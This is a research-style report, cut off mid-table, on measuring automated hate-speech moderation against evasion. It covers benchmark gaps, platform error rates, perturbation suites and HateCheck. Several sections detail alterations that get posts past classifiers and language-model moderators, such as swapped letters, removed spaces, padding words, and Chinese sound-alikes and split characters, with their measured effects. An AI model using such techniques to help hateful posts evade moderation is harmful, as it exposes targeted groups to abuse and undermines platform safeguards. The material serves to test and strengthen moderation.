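# Measuring how well automated moderation withstands evasion: fixed tests, adaptive attacks and evasive posts from real platforms

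## How automated moderation works and how posters evade it

Automated content moderation uses software, called the moderator in this report, to decide whether a post on a social network, forum or comment page breaks the site's rules. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so the moderator makes the first decision on most of them and, increasingly, the final decision as well. Employees and contractors, called human reviewers, check some of its decisions.

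Much of the research on automated moderators concerns hate speech, which attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Some people who post hate speech, called evaders, change its spelling, spacing or wording so that the moderator misses it but readers still understand it. Researchers disagree about how to measure a moderator's resistance to evaders. This matters in practice because moderators that score well on a clean benchmark (a labelled test set of ordinary posts) miss much more on live platforms.

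### The path of one post

A hypothetical platform has a single, harmless rule that nobody may praise pineapple on pizza. A user submits the post "Pineapple makes every pizza better."

The moderator gives the post a score, often a number between 0 and 1. Separate software compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to human reviewers. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tiers as common across modern platforms, with human reviewers taking the cases on which the moderator has low confidence. Suppose a platform deletes posts that score above 0.9 and demotes those that score above 0.7. If the pineapple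 post scores 0.85, it stays up, but few people see it. To reach a normal audience, its writer only needs to get the score below 0.7.

Platforms set their own thresholds and change them. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, the company then halved its mistakes in the United States, partly by raising the thresholds of its automated systems. Raising a threshold means fewer innocent posts are removed, but it also lets through more posts that break the rules and makes evasion easier.

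Meta's systems also compare new posts with ones already known to break the rules, and act on exact or very close matches. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline in three versions: the original image, a screenshot of it with a menu bar, and a near-identical image in which two small wording changes make the headline true. It is hard to set a matching threshold that is loose enough to catch the screenshot but strict enough to leave the true version up.

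Users can still report a post that gets past automated moderation. Meta has relied more on these reports to find hateful content since January 2025, when it moved away from looking for such content proactively, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. But a person may not review the report. Meta explains that when its technology can analyse the reported post, the technology automatically takes action or takes none. An evasive post may therefore only be checked again by the same kind of software. If its audience is sympathetic, perhaps nobody will report it at all.

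The last step is the appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that users can still contest decisions and that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. Both can be true if few appeals reach the final decision.

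Human reviewers are getting scarcer at each of these stages. AI tools handled half of Meta's review tasks by June 2026, and the company wanted them to handle 90% by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that the target covers only certain content formats. Meta employees have since complained to the Guardian that the new systems handle nuance badly, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. In a statement quoted by Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more real violations. Those are the company's own averages, and the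 quoted statement has no separate figure for posts written to escape detection, which is the figure that matters for evasion. A human reviewer reads roughly what the evader's audience reads, so a trick that leaves a message clear to the audience will usually leave it clear to the reviewer.

### Keyword filters, classifiers and language models

The oldest kind of automated moderator is a keyword filter, which flags any post containing a word on a forbidden list. On the pineapple platform, it would flag every post containing "pineapple", including "I would never put pineapple on pizza", which breaks no rule. It would also miss "pine apple". The platform can add each new spelling to the list, but if it adds "apple" on its own, it will also delete recipes for apple pie.

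To build a trained classifier, developers collect posts, pay people to label them as acceptable or not, and adjust a model until its scores match the labels. Many of these classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They handle negation and context better than word lists do, but they can also learn shortcuts. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate. All five let through too much hate phrased without such words, and they flagged too much counter-speech (replies that challenge hate) and too many slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed.

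The newest automated moderators are large language models. The platform gives the model a prompt containing its written rule and the post, and the model judges whether the post breaks the rule. To change the rule, staff can edit the prompt instead of labelling thousands of new examples. These models were also trained on far more slang and misspellings than any labelled dataset contains. Meta claims that its newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can keep up with fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. The results it published with that claim cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but not hate speech.

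Smaller sites and most researchers use moderation services run by other companies, and two of these services are closing. The best-known, Perspective, was launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, including comments at the New York Times. It will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page, but the company is offering no direct help to users who must move elsewhere and stopped taking new requests for access after February. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on March 15, 2027. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, grades content by severity, while the old service gave a yes or no, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is still running and is free, though the company withdrew its older text-only models in October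 2025. The current model takes images as well as text and returns an overall flag plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Customers decide how to act on the results, and OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it for review or taking action on the account.

These closures matter for the evidence on evasion because much of it relies on Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. When other researchers rescored one well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. ("Toxic" here means rude or disrespectful in general, which is broader than hate speech.) Two evasion results against Perspective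 from different years may therefore describe two different models. The team has saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will help with old comparisons but can't show how the service would have judged a newly altered post.

### Why small changes in spelling matter

Classifiers and language models usually work on tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, and replaces each with a number. The list usually has tens of thousands of entries. Common words tend to have their own entries, but the tokenizer splits a rare or misspelled word into smaller pieces that are on the list.

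Suppose the list contains "pineapple" as one entry. During training, its number appeared often in posts that broke the rule, so the classifier learned to raise the score when it appears. If someone types "pinaepple" instead, the tokenizer might split it into "pina", "ep" and "ple", whose numbers the classifier has seen only in unrelated words, if at all. The classifier loses the cue it relied on, but a person can still read the word easily. Inserting a space to make "pine apple" has a similar effect, because the pieces are now the names of a tree and a different fruit. Replacing a letter with one that looks identical on screen can also change the numbers, because the two characters can have different codes.

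A change like this, which alters a text's form but is meant to preserve its meaning, is called a perturbation. How much it disrupts a model depends on what the model was trained on. A model trained on thousands of misspellings can learn what the fragments of a misspelled word mean together, and large language models often do. Some information, however, never reaches the model. Yang and colleagues note that automated moderators work mainly on tokenized text and may capture only part of what readers take from spacing, emphasis and the arrangement of words on the page.

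### Evasion, noise and implicit hate

Many people write odd-looking posts without trying to evade moderation. "Pineaple makes every pizza better" probably contains a typo, "Pineapple oan a pizza is pure braw" is Scots, and "pineapple on pizza slaps" is slang. All three praise the banned topping, but any of them might score lower than the standard English sentence because the moderator was trained on fewer posts like it.

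Typing errors fall more or less anywhere in a sentence, but an evader deliberately alters the word that matters, checks whether the post stays up, and keeps using whatever worked. An automated moderator could therefore handle random typing errors well and still do badly against someone who picks the one change it cannot handle. With dialect, the danger is often that harmless posts are flagged. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers mistook harmless African-American English for hate, so a platform that treats unusual spelling as a warning sign may end up silencing people for how they ordinarily write.

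Implicit hate is a separate problem. It conveys contempt through stereotype, sarcasm, irony or metaphor, without slurs or openly hateful words. In the pineapple example, the equivalent would be "A pizza without fruit is only half finished." Correcting the spelling wouldn't help, because the moderator has to work out what the sentence implies. People write like this for many reasons, and many would say the same thing in conversation, where there is no moderator to avoid. But a post can be both implicit and evasive, as when someone rewrites an openly hateful sentence as insinuation to get it past a moderator.

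The same text can be evasive from one poster and ordinary from another. Suppose two people write "I love pine apple on pizza", one because they have always spelled it that way and the other because their last post was removed and they added the space to get the next one through. A moderator that reads only the text must give both posts the same score. Perspective worked this way, scoring a short passage without information about the speaker, the target or the surrounding conversation. A researcher labelling the posts afterwards can't tell them apart either without seeing the account's history or asking the poster. The difference may not matter to the platform, because both posts break the rule. But algospeak is wording that users adopt to avoid automated moderation while remaining understandable to other people, so estimating how common it is requires judging posters' motives, which the text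 alone can't establish.

### Counting the errors

The counts below come from an invented example. A moderator with a fixed threshold checks 1,000 posts, 100 of which break the rule. An evader then alters those 100 posts, and the moderator checks them again.

| Posts | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking, as first written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Rule-breaking, after alteration | 30 | 70 | 100 |

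Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator flags, and low recall means under-moderation. In this example, recall was 80% (80 of 100 posts) before the alteration and 30% after it. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. Before the alteration, 80 of the 125 flagged posts did, so precision was 64%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the moderator flags by mistake, and a high rate means over-moderation. Here it was 5% (45 of 900 posts).

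All of these figures change when the platform moves its threshold. Average precision avoids this by using only the ranking of posts from highest score to lowest. It is the mean of the precision values at each rule-breaking post, where each value covers that post and all those ranked above it. If a list of five posts has its two rule-breaking ones in first and third place, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is about 0.83. A perfect ranking, with every rule-breaking post above all the others, scores 1.

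The attack success rate is the share of harmful texts that pass the moderator after alteration. In the table it is 70%, but 20 of the 100 posts passed even before they were altered. If those 20 still pass, alteration got 50 of the 80 posts that the moderator used to catch through, or 62.5%. Some studies count only those 80 posts. The 70% also includes any altered posts that people can no longer read. If readers understand only 42 of the 70 posts that passed, the success rate with readability required is 42%.

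Platforms also publish a proactive rate, which is easy to mistake for recall. In *How technology detects violations*, written before the changes of 2025, Meta states that for most kinds of violation its technology finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before any user reports it. That percentage covers only content Meta acted on, so it excludes posts that everybody missed, and successful evasion hardly changes it. Suppose that users report three of the 70 altered posts that passed in the table, and the platform removes them. The moderator then found 30 of the 33 posts removed, which gives a proactive rate of 91%, although recall is 30%.

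Measuring recall against evaders requires evasive posts, and researchers disagree about where to get them. Supporters of fixed tests write altered examples in advance and give every moderator the same set, so that the scores are comparable. Others prefer adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the moderator under test or its outputs to search for wording that gets through. They argue that real evaders also learn from what the platform takes down. A third group collects field samples, which are posts taken from real platforms, and argues that only these show which changes posters make.

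## Why benchmark scores overstate performance on a live platform

Evasion is only one possible reason why automated moderators do worse on live platforms than on clean benchmarks. The other reasons would remain even if no poster tried to evade detection.

### A random day on Twitter

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest measurement of the gap. For the HateDay sample, the team drew 240,000 tweets at random from everything users posted on Twitter (now X) in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. The sample has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the team used the majority label. "Offensive" meant insults, threats and swearing that did not attack anyone as a member of a group. On average, 0.7%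 of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The team then used HateDay to test Perspective, the most downloaded public classifiers for each language or country, and two small language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. For comparison, they ran the same moderators on a pool of clean academic hate speech datasets and on HateCheck, a set of functional tests with short, purpose-written cases. The mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

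No threshold gave even the best moderator for each HateDay sample both a precision and a recall above 50%. The best moderators had a mean average precision of 23.1% in the five European languages, compared with 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. All these figures are rough because the random samples contain so few hateful tweets (31 in Kenya's).

### How rare hate lowers precision

Average precision depends heavily on how much of the test set is hateful, so the drop from 87.2% to 9.4% across the three scores can't be read as a fall in ability. If a moderator scores posts at random, the hateful ones are scattered evenly through the ranking. The precision at each of them, and therefore the average, is then roughly the share of hateful posts in the whole set. A random moderator would score about 0.7% on HateDay and about 70% on HateCheck, where roughly seven in ten cases are hateful. In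 four academic datasets that *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) used to compare moderators, the share of texts labelled as hate or abuse ranged from 6% to 32%.

The moderators score about 13 times the random result on HateDay but only about 1.2 times on HateCheck, which makes them look better on HateDay. This comparison unfairly favors HateDay, because even a perfect moderator could score only 1.4 times the random result on HateCheck.

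Suppose a moderator always flags 90% of hateful posts and 5% of all others. The table shows its results on 100,000 posts from a platform where 0.7% of posts are hateful, and on a balanced test of the same size.

| | Live platform | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 700 | 50,000 |
| Other posts | 99,300 | 50,000 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 630 | 45,000 |
| Other posts flagged | 4,965 | 2,500 |
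| Precision | 11% | 95% |

On the platform, the moderator wrongly flags nearly eight posts for each hateful one it catches. To reach even 50% precision without catching fewer hateful posts, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.6%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides missed hateful posts when such posts are rare. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 133 labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. The model was right about 97.7% of them but found only one of the three hateful posts. A moderator that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy, because the other 130 posts were not hateful. Three hateful posts are far too few to judge how well GPT-4o detects hate speech.

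If human reviewers check everything the moderator flags, lower precision gives them more posts to read. The share of all posts they must read is recall times prevalence, divided by precision, which is 5.6% for the moderator in the table. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that to catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone. Reading 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries studied.

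Those estimates also give a rough idea of how much of the gap prevalence alone could explain. A moderator that flags 10% of tweets and catches 80% of the hateful ones also flags about 9.5% of the other tweets. On a test where half the posts are hateful, the same two rates would give a precision of 89%. Much of the gap could therefore appear even if live posts were no harder to judge than benchmark posts. To find out how much, researchers could remove hateful posts from a clean benchmark until only 0.7% of it is hateful and score the moderators again.

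### A stronger model on the same day's tweets

HateDay's two language models were small even for 2024. A follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.1, a far more capable OpenAI model from 2025, on random tweets from the same day, 30,000 in each of the eight languages. This time the annotators followed Twitter's hateful conduct policy, which did not protect political groups, and the mean prevalence was 0.29%. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Perspective was the best of the older classifiers in every language, with an average precision between 2% (Turkish) and 31% (French).

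GPT-5.1's result may partly reflect its instructions. The prompt counted subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hate, whereas the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement to violence, so a model following the prompt would flag some posts that the annotators had not labelled as hate. GPT-5.1 was also given each tweet without the surrounding conversation. Stronger models have come out since, and a prompt that matched the annotators' rules might well raise precision. But because the prevalence of hate is only 0.29%, a model with 90% recall would need a false positive rate below 0.3% for half of the posts it flagged to be hateful.

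The older classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. About half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, which is useful if human reviewers start at the top. The team simulated a review queue that also favoured tweets with many early likes, replies and reposts. The most engaging 11% of hateful tweets drew 80% of the early engagement with hate, so reviewers could prevent most of the exposure by finding a small share of the hateful tweets. In the simulation, Twitter's reported staffing was enough to prevent 24.5% of that engagement on average. Preventing 80% across all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

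That conclusion assumes that posters do not react to the queue. If human reviewers read only the top few per cent of the ranking, a modest drop in score may keep them from seeing a post.

### Other causes of the gap

At the prevalence of hate in HateDay, annotators must read about 140 random tweets to find one that is hateful. Many dataset builders save money by searching for likely hate instead. One widely used Twitter dataset, by Davidson and colleagues, began with a search for known hateful phrases. Even so, Gröndahl and colleagues report that crowd workers judged only about 5% of the tweets hateful and about three quarters offensive but not hateful. A moderator that has learned the searched phrases will do well on such a dataset but miss posts on the platform that express hate in other words. The search also misses any phrase that a poster has respelled, so benchmarks built this way contain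 few evasive posts.

Datasets also use different definitions of hate, and a classifier learns the definition used in its training data. Gröndahl and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with four kinds of classifier and four datasets. They measured F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high, and averaged it over the hateful and ordinary classes. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, scores ran from 0.63 to 0.87, and the kind of classifier mattered little. When they tested a trained classifier on a different dataset, scores ran from 0.11 to 0.51. Some of the drop came from a change of task, since one dataset recorded personal attacks between Wikipedia editors and another recorded racism and sexism on Twitter, but moving a classifier to a live platform changes the task too.

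Those classifiers predate BERT, but newer ones have the same problem. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, had an F1 of 85.3% on one benchmark and 55.5% on another. They also trained a Llama model of the same size on 67,000 synthetic texts about 34 groups, which raised its mean F1 across four benchmarks from 70.7% to 78.4%. All four benchmarks are clean, so the gain may not hold on a random sample.

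Which groups a dataset covers seems to matter more than its size. In HateDay, detection was better where academic datasets concentrated on the groups that people on Twitter attacked, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. The number of labelled examples had no significant correlation with performance. Political hate made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample, but academic datasets mostly neglect it. Twelve samples are too few to rule out other explanations, and the 2026 follow-up does not clearly support this one. It excluded political hate, yet the mean average precision of the best moderator in each language was 15%, compared with 18% in HateDay. Excluding political hate also made hate rarer, which lowers the score, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

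Automated moderators also wrongly label offensive language as hate. About a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each HateDay sample were offensive but not hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues tested five classifiers on offensive but non-hateful tweets, and four labelled at least 60% of them as hate. The fifth did better only because its small vocabulary turned much of the text into unknown words. When the researchers inserted a swear word into "I love you", Perspective's toxicity score rose from 0.02 to 0.77. Such errors are a serious problem on a live platform because offensive tweets are so common there, outnumbering hateful ones in HateDay by between 2.5 and 19 to one.

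Some of the moderators' apparent errors may be disagreements about the correct label. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of HateDay's tweets, but most tweets are obviously neutral, which inflates this figure as it does accuracy. The 2026 study's annotators scored 0.50 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In HateDay, moderators were also more likely to miss hateful tweets on which the annotators had disagreed.

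A benchmark can also overstate performance when the same people wrote its training and test posts, as Arango, Pérez and Poblete pointed out in 2019 in *Hate Speech Detection Is Not as Easy as You May Think*. If a few prolific users wrote most of the hateful posts in a dataset, a random split puts some of each user's posts in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then score well by recognising those users' habits, which won't help it with posts by other people. Training and test data may also share some of the same public posts, which could explain why one Indonesian classifier had an average precision of 90.2% on the academic datasets and 3.5% on HateDay.

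Evasion belongs on this list, but HateDay does not show how much of the gap it explains. The annotators did not record whether a hateful tweet had been altered to get past a moderator, and they labelled any they failed to decode as harmless. Overall recall combines recall on plain hate with recall on evasive hate, so researchers cannot work out either one without also knowing what share of hateful posts is evasive. Evasion can explain missed posts, but not why moderators flag ordinary swearing or tweets that quote hate in order to criticise it, which were both common errors in HateDay. The invented moderator in the table had a precision of 11% on a platform with no evaders.

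### The error rates that platforms publish

Platforms could answer many of these questions from their own data, and European Union law now makes them publish some of it. The Digital Services Act requires them to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million users in the EU, must break the accuracy figures down by official language. A regulation from 2024 specifies accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, along with an account of how the platform calculated them. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed the first reports to follow the new template, which cover the second half of 2025. The platforms gave these overall figures:

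| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy of 100%, presumably rounded, is compatible with a recall of 52% because posts that break the rules are rare. YouTube's recall is harder to believe because, taken literally, it means that automated systems find 15 of every 10,000 items that break the rules. YouTube also reports about 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the same period. If automated systems took most of them, about 20 billion items must have broken the rules, so the company is probably counting something unusual.

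The high recall figures also deserve caution. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who all work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that a platform cannot measure recall without finding violations among the posts it left up. A platform that searches those posts badly will report high recall however much it misses. Tonneau and colleagues (2026), who searched Twitter from outside the company, found that about 80% of the hateful tweets from the day HateDay covers were still online five months later. Users may have deleted some of the other 20% themselves. X's report for 2025 covers a later period and every kind of violation, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the official figure alone gives a very different impression.

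The law also doesn't define "accuracy." A platform may calculate it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, and then improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. Platforms don't have to set a target in advance either, so there may be none to judge the figure against.

Several reports did not meet even these rules. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead of by language, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. X covered seven of the EU's 24 official languages, while Facebook and Instagram covered all of them. The overall figures also combine hate speech with every other kind of violation. Even a complete breakdown by language would not show how the moderators handle posts altered to escape detection.

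Agarwal and colleagues propose checking such claims using appeals and user reports. If a platform makes *D* removals and reverses *R* of them on appeal because they were wrong from the start, at least *R*/*D* of its removals were mistakes. With a million removals and 47,000 reversals, precision can be at most 95.3%. Platforms reverse enough decisions in practice for this to be useful. Over two years, EU users contested about 165 million decisions, and platforms reversed about 30% of them.

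User reports set a similar limit on recall. If a platform correctly removes *T* posts, and later removes another *C* that it had left up until users reported them, its recall is at most *T*/(*T* + *C*), or 87.7% if *T* is 1,000,000 and *C* is 140,000. The limit holds however few people file reports, but it is less informative when there are fewer reports. Evasive posts with a sympathetic audience may go unreported and so never be counted in *C*.

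## The case for fixed tests: perturbation suites and functional test cases

Platforms' published error rates and random samples such as HateDay do not separate evasive posts from the other posts a moderator misses. Supporters of fixed tests solve this by writing the evasive posts themselves before they test any moderator. If they do so by altering ordinary posts that break the rule, they can compare the moderator's recall before and after the alteration. Any drop must come from the alteration, because nothing else about the posts has changed.

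Fixed tests appeal largely for practical reasons. Once the cases exist, anyone who can submit text to a moderator can run the test cheaply, repeat it after an update and compare the result with another moderator's. Every moderator gets the same cases, so a low score can't be due to an unusually clever attacker.

A fixed test can also show where a model needs improvement. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) argue that an overall score on an ordinary dataset gives little idea of which posts a model gets wrong, and can be deceptively high if the model has learned shortcuts that work only on that dataset. They recommend functional tests, each a group of short cases written to check one named ability. Other researchers build perturbation suites by using a program to alter existing posts according to set rules.

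### Six alterations from 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues built an early perturbation suite and used it to test seven hate speech classifiers. They assumed that an evader controls the text but can't see inside the classifier, and they automated six alterations such a person could make. Two change the words, by swapping letters in the middle of a word or replacing letters with similar-looking digits. Two change the word boundaries, by splitting words with a space or deleting every space. The last two leave the hateful text alone and add 10 to 50 unrelated words after it. One takes these words from a list of common English words, and the other takes them from the harmless texts in the classifier's training data, which the evader would have to know or guess.

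The team altered only the hateful texts and measured F1 for the hateful class. The harmless texts stayed the same, so the number of false alarms did too, and any fall in F1 comes from hateful texts that the classifier no longer detected. The table shows the results for two of the seven classifiers. One is a simple statistical model that uses short runs of characters and was trained on Wikipedia comments. The other is a neural network that uses whole words and was trained on tweets. For the "retrained" columns, the team added copies of the training texts, altered by the same rule, to the training data.

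| Alteration | Character-based | Character-based, retrained | Word-based | Word-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Words from harmless training texts added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

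Removing the spaces brought all five word-based classifiers down to 0.01 or less. Such a classifier treats "Pineapplemakeseverypizzabetter" as a single word, one that wasn't in its training data. Retraining can't help, because it would work only if exactly the same run-together sentence appeared again. The two character-based classifiers could still match many of the letter sequences, and neither fell below 0.47 on any of the six alterations.

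The retrained scores are encouraging, but they apply to an evader who uses a rule the developers already know. A digit always replaces the same letter, so the classifier can learn the new spellings. Swapped letters are harder to prepare for, because a long word can be misspelled in many ways. For the word-based classifier in the table, a spell-checker worked about as well as retraining, raising its score on swapped letters from 0.40 to 0.67.

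Gröndahl and colleagues also tested Perspective, using nine insulting sentences from a 2017 study by Hosseini and colleagues. Hosseini's team had inserted typos, spaces and punctuation by hand, which lowered Perspective's toxicity scores to between 0.02 and 0.20. When Gröndahl's team submitted the same altered sentences a year later, they scored between 0.38 and 0.94, so Jigsaw had evidently improved the model. Gröndahl's team then removed the spaces from the original sentences and added one friendly word to each. All nine scores fell to 0.37 or lower, which Perspective's scale described as unlikely to be considered toxic.

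This small episode supports both sides of the argument about fixed tests. Repeating old cases revealed that Perspective had changed, which users could not have learned from a version number. But its better results on those cases did not mean it could handle a new combination of alterations.

The scores of zero came from older tokenizers, which turned a whole post into one unknown word when its spaces were removed. Modern tokenizers no longer do this.

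### Newer suites for Chinese

Much recent work on perturbation suites concerns Chinese, which offers evaders more options than English. Many characters sound alike, and many consist of smaller components that a writer can separate or replace.

For *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced roughly 30% of the characters in each of 4,582 posts, about half of them offensive, with sound-alikes or emojis. Replacing more made the posts hard to understand. They altered the harmless posts too, and when choosing those they favored ones with swear words, so that a moderator could not succeed by looking for those words alone. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.796 on unaltered posts to 0.727 with sound-alikes and 0.754 with emojis. They then added each sentence's pronunciation, spelled in Latin letters, to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score on the sound-alikes to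 0.741 but lowered it on unaltered posts to 0.763, so a platform where few posts are disguised would probably lose more than it gained.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried eight alterations in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, with up to about 2,500 toxic posts for each. People rated the altered posts for readability from 1 to 5, and the team discarded those that scored below 3. OpenAI's o3-mini caught 91.8% of the unaltered posts and an average of 70.1% of the altered ones. It caught 92.1% when the words were in traditional instead of simplified characters, but only 48.6% when they were replaced by sound-alikes. The average estimates recall against someone who picks an alteration at random. An evader who has noticed which posts stay up will do better, so the lowest figure is more informative.

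The results also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o caught 72.6% of the altered posts when its instructions were in Chinese and 44.3% when they were in English. Two teams that write different prompts are therefore testing different moderators, even if they use the same fixed test.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, built the most carefully controlled of these suites. They broke characters into their components or replaced components with look-alike symbols from other scripts. For each post, they altered only the words that decide its label, only the remaining words, or both. They tested 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and made 176,916 comparisons between a model's decision on an altered post and its decision on the original.

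On average, the share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and by 12.5 points when both parts of the post were altered. Altering the decisive words hurt performance more than altering the rest, as expected if the models rely on those words. Warning the models about disguised characters helped only slightly. With text input, the warning raised the share of originally correct decisions that stayed correct after the alteration from 83.6% to 84.6% for characters split into components, and from 76.2% to 77.6% for look-alike symbols.

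Some of the changed decisions probably have little to do with evasion. Across all the comparisons, the models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original posts, yet their accuracy fell by just 5 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. This suggests that the models were often close to undecided, and that a small change to a post could change the decision in either direction. The posts were also hard for people to label. Two annotators first labelled them independently, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.33, before the team settled on final labels.

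The suite also includes harmless posts, and false alarms on these rose by 4.7 points when their characters were altered. A suite with only harmful posts would have missed this increase.

Wang and colleagues tested readability more directly than the 2018 study, which relied on earlier findings about how people read scrambled words. Two annotators looked at 572 altered characters without context and identified the original in 99.1% of their answers. This supports the claim that readers can decode single characters, though reading a whole post of them takes more effort.

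Developers can also use perturbations as a quick routine check. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), which presents a detector for harmful Chinese chat, includes a test on 500 altered cases. Replacing half of the content words with their Latin spelling lowered F1 by only 0.0014. A check like this would catch an obvious weakness, but the developers choose the alterations themselves.

The alterations may also differ from the ones posters make. ToxiCloakCN's sound-alikes come from a dictionary. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) instead collected a field sample of 500 offensive posts that users of the Chinese platform RedNote had disguised.

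### How HateCheck works

Functional testing comes from software engineering, where testers check whether a program gives the specified output for a given input, without examining its code. Röttger and colleagues applied the idea to hate speech in HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English cases that test 29 abilities, which the team calls functions.

To choose the functions, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderators remove counter-speech because it repeats the hateful words it criticises, so the team wrote tests for counter-speech. They started with 59 functions and kept only those they could test with a single text and a clear label. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

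Eighteen functions consist of hateful cases and 11 of harmless ones. The harmless cases resemble hateful ones but differ in a way that changes the correct answer. On the pineapple platform, a pair might be "Pineapple belongs on every pizza" and "Pineapple belongs on no pizza." A moderator that relies only on the word "pineapple" will get one of them wrong.

The team wrote most cases as templates with a gap for the name of a group, and filled the gap with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team removed that case and all others from the same template.

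They tested two BERT classifiers, one trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and the other on a larger set by Founta and colleagues. They also tested Perspective and SiftNinja, a commercial service from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly in some of the functions.

| Function | Correct label | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
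|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expression of strong dislike | Hateful | 140 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | Hateful | 133 | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
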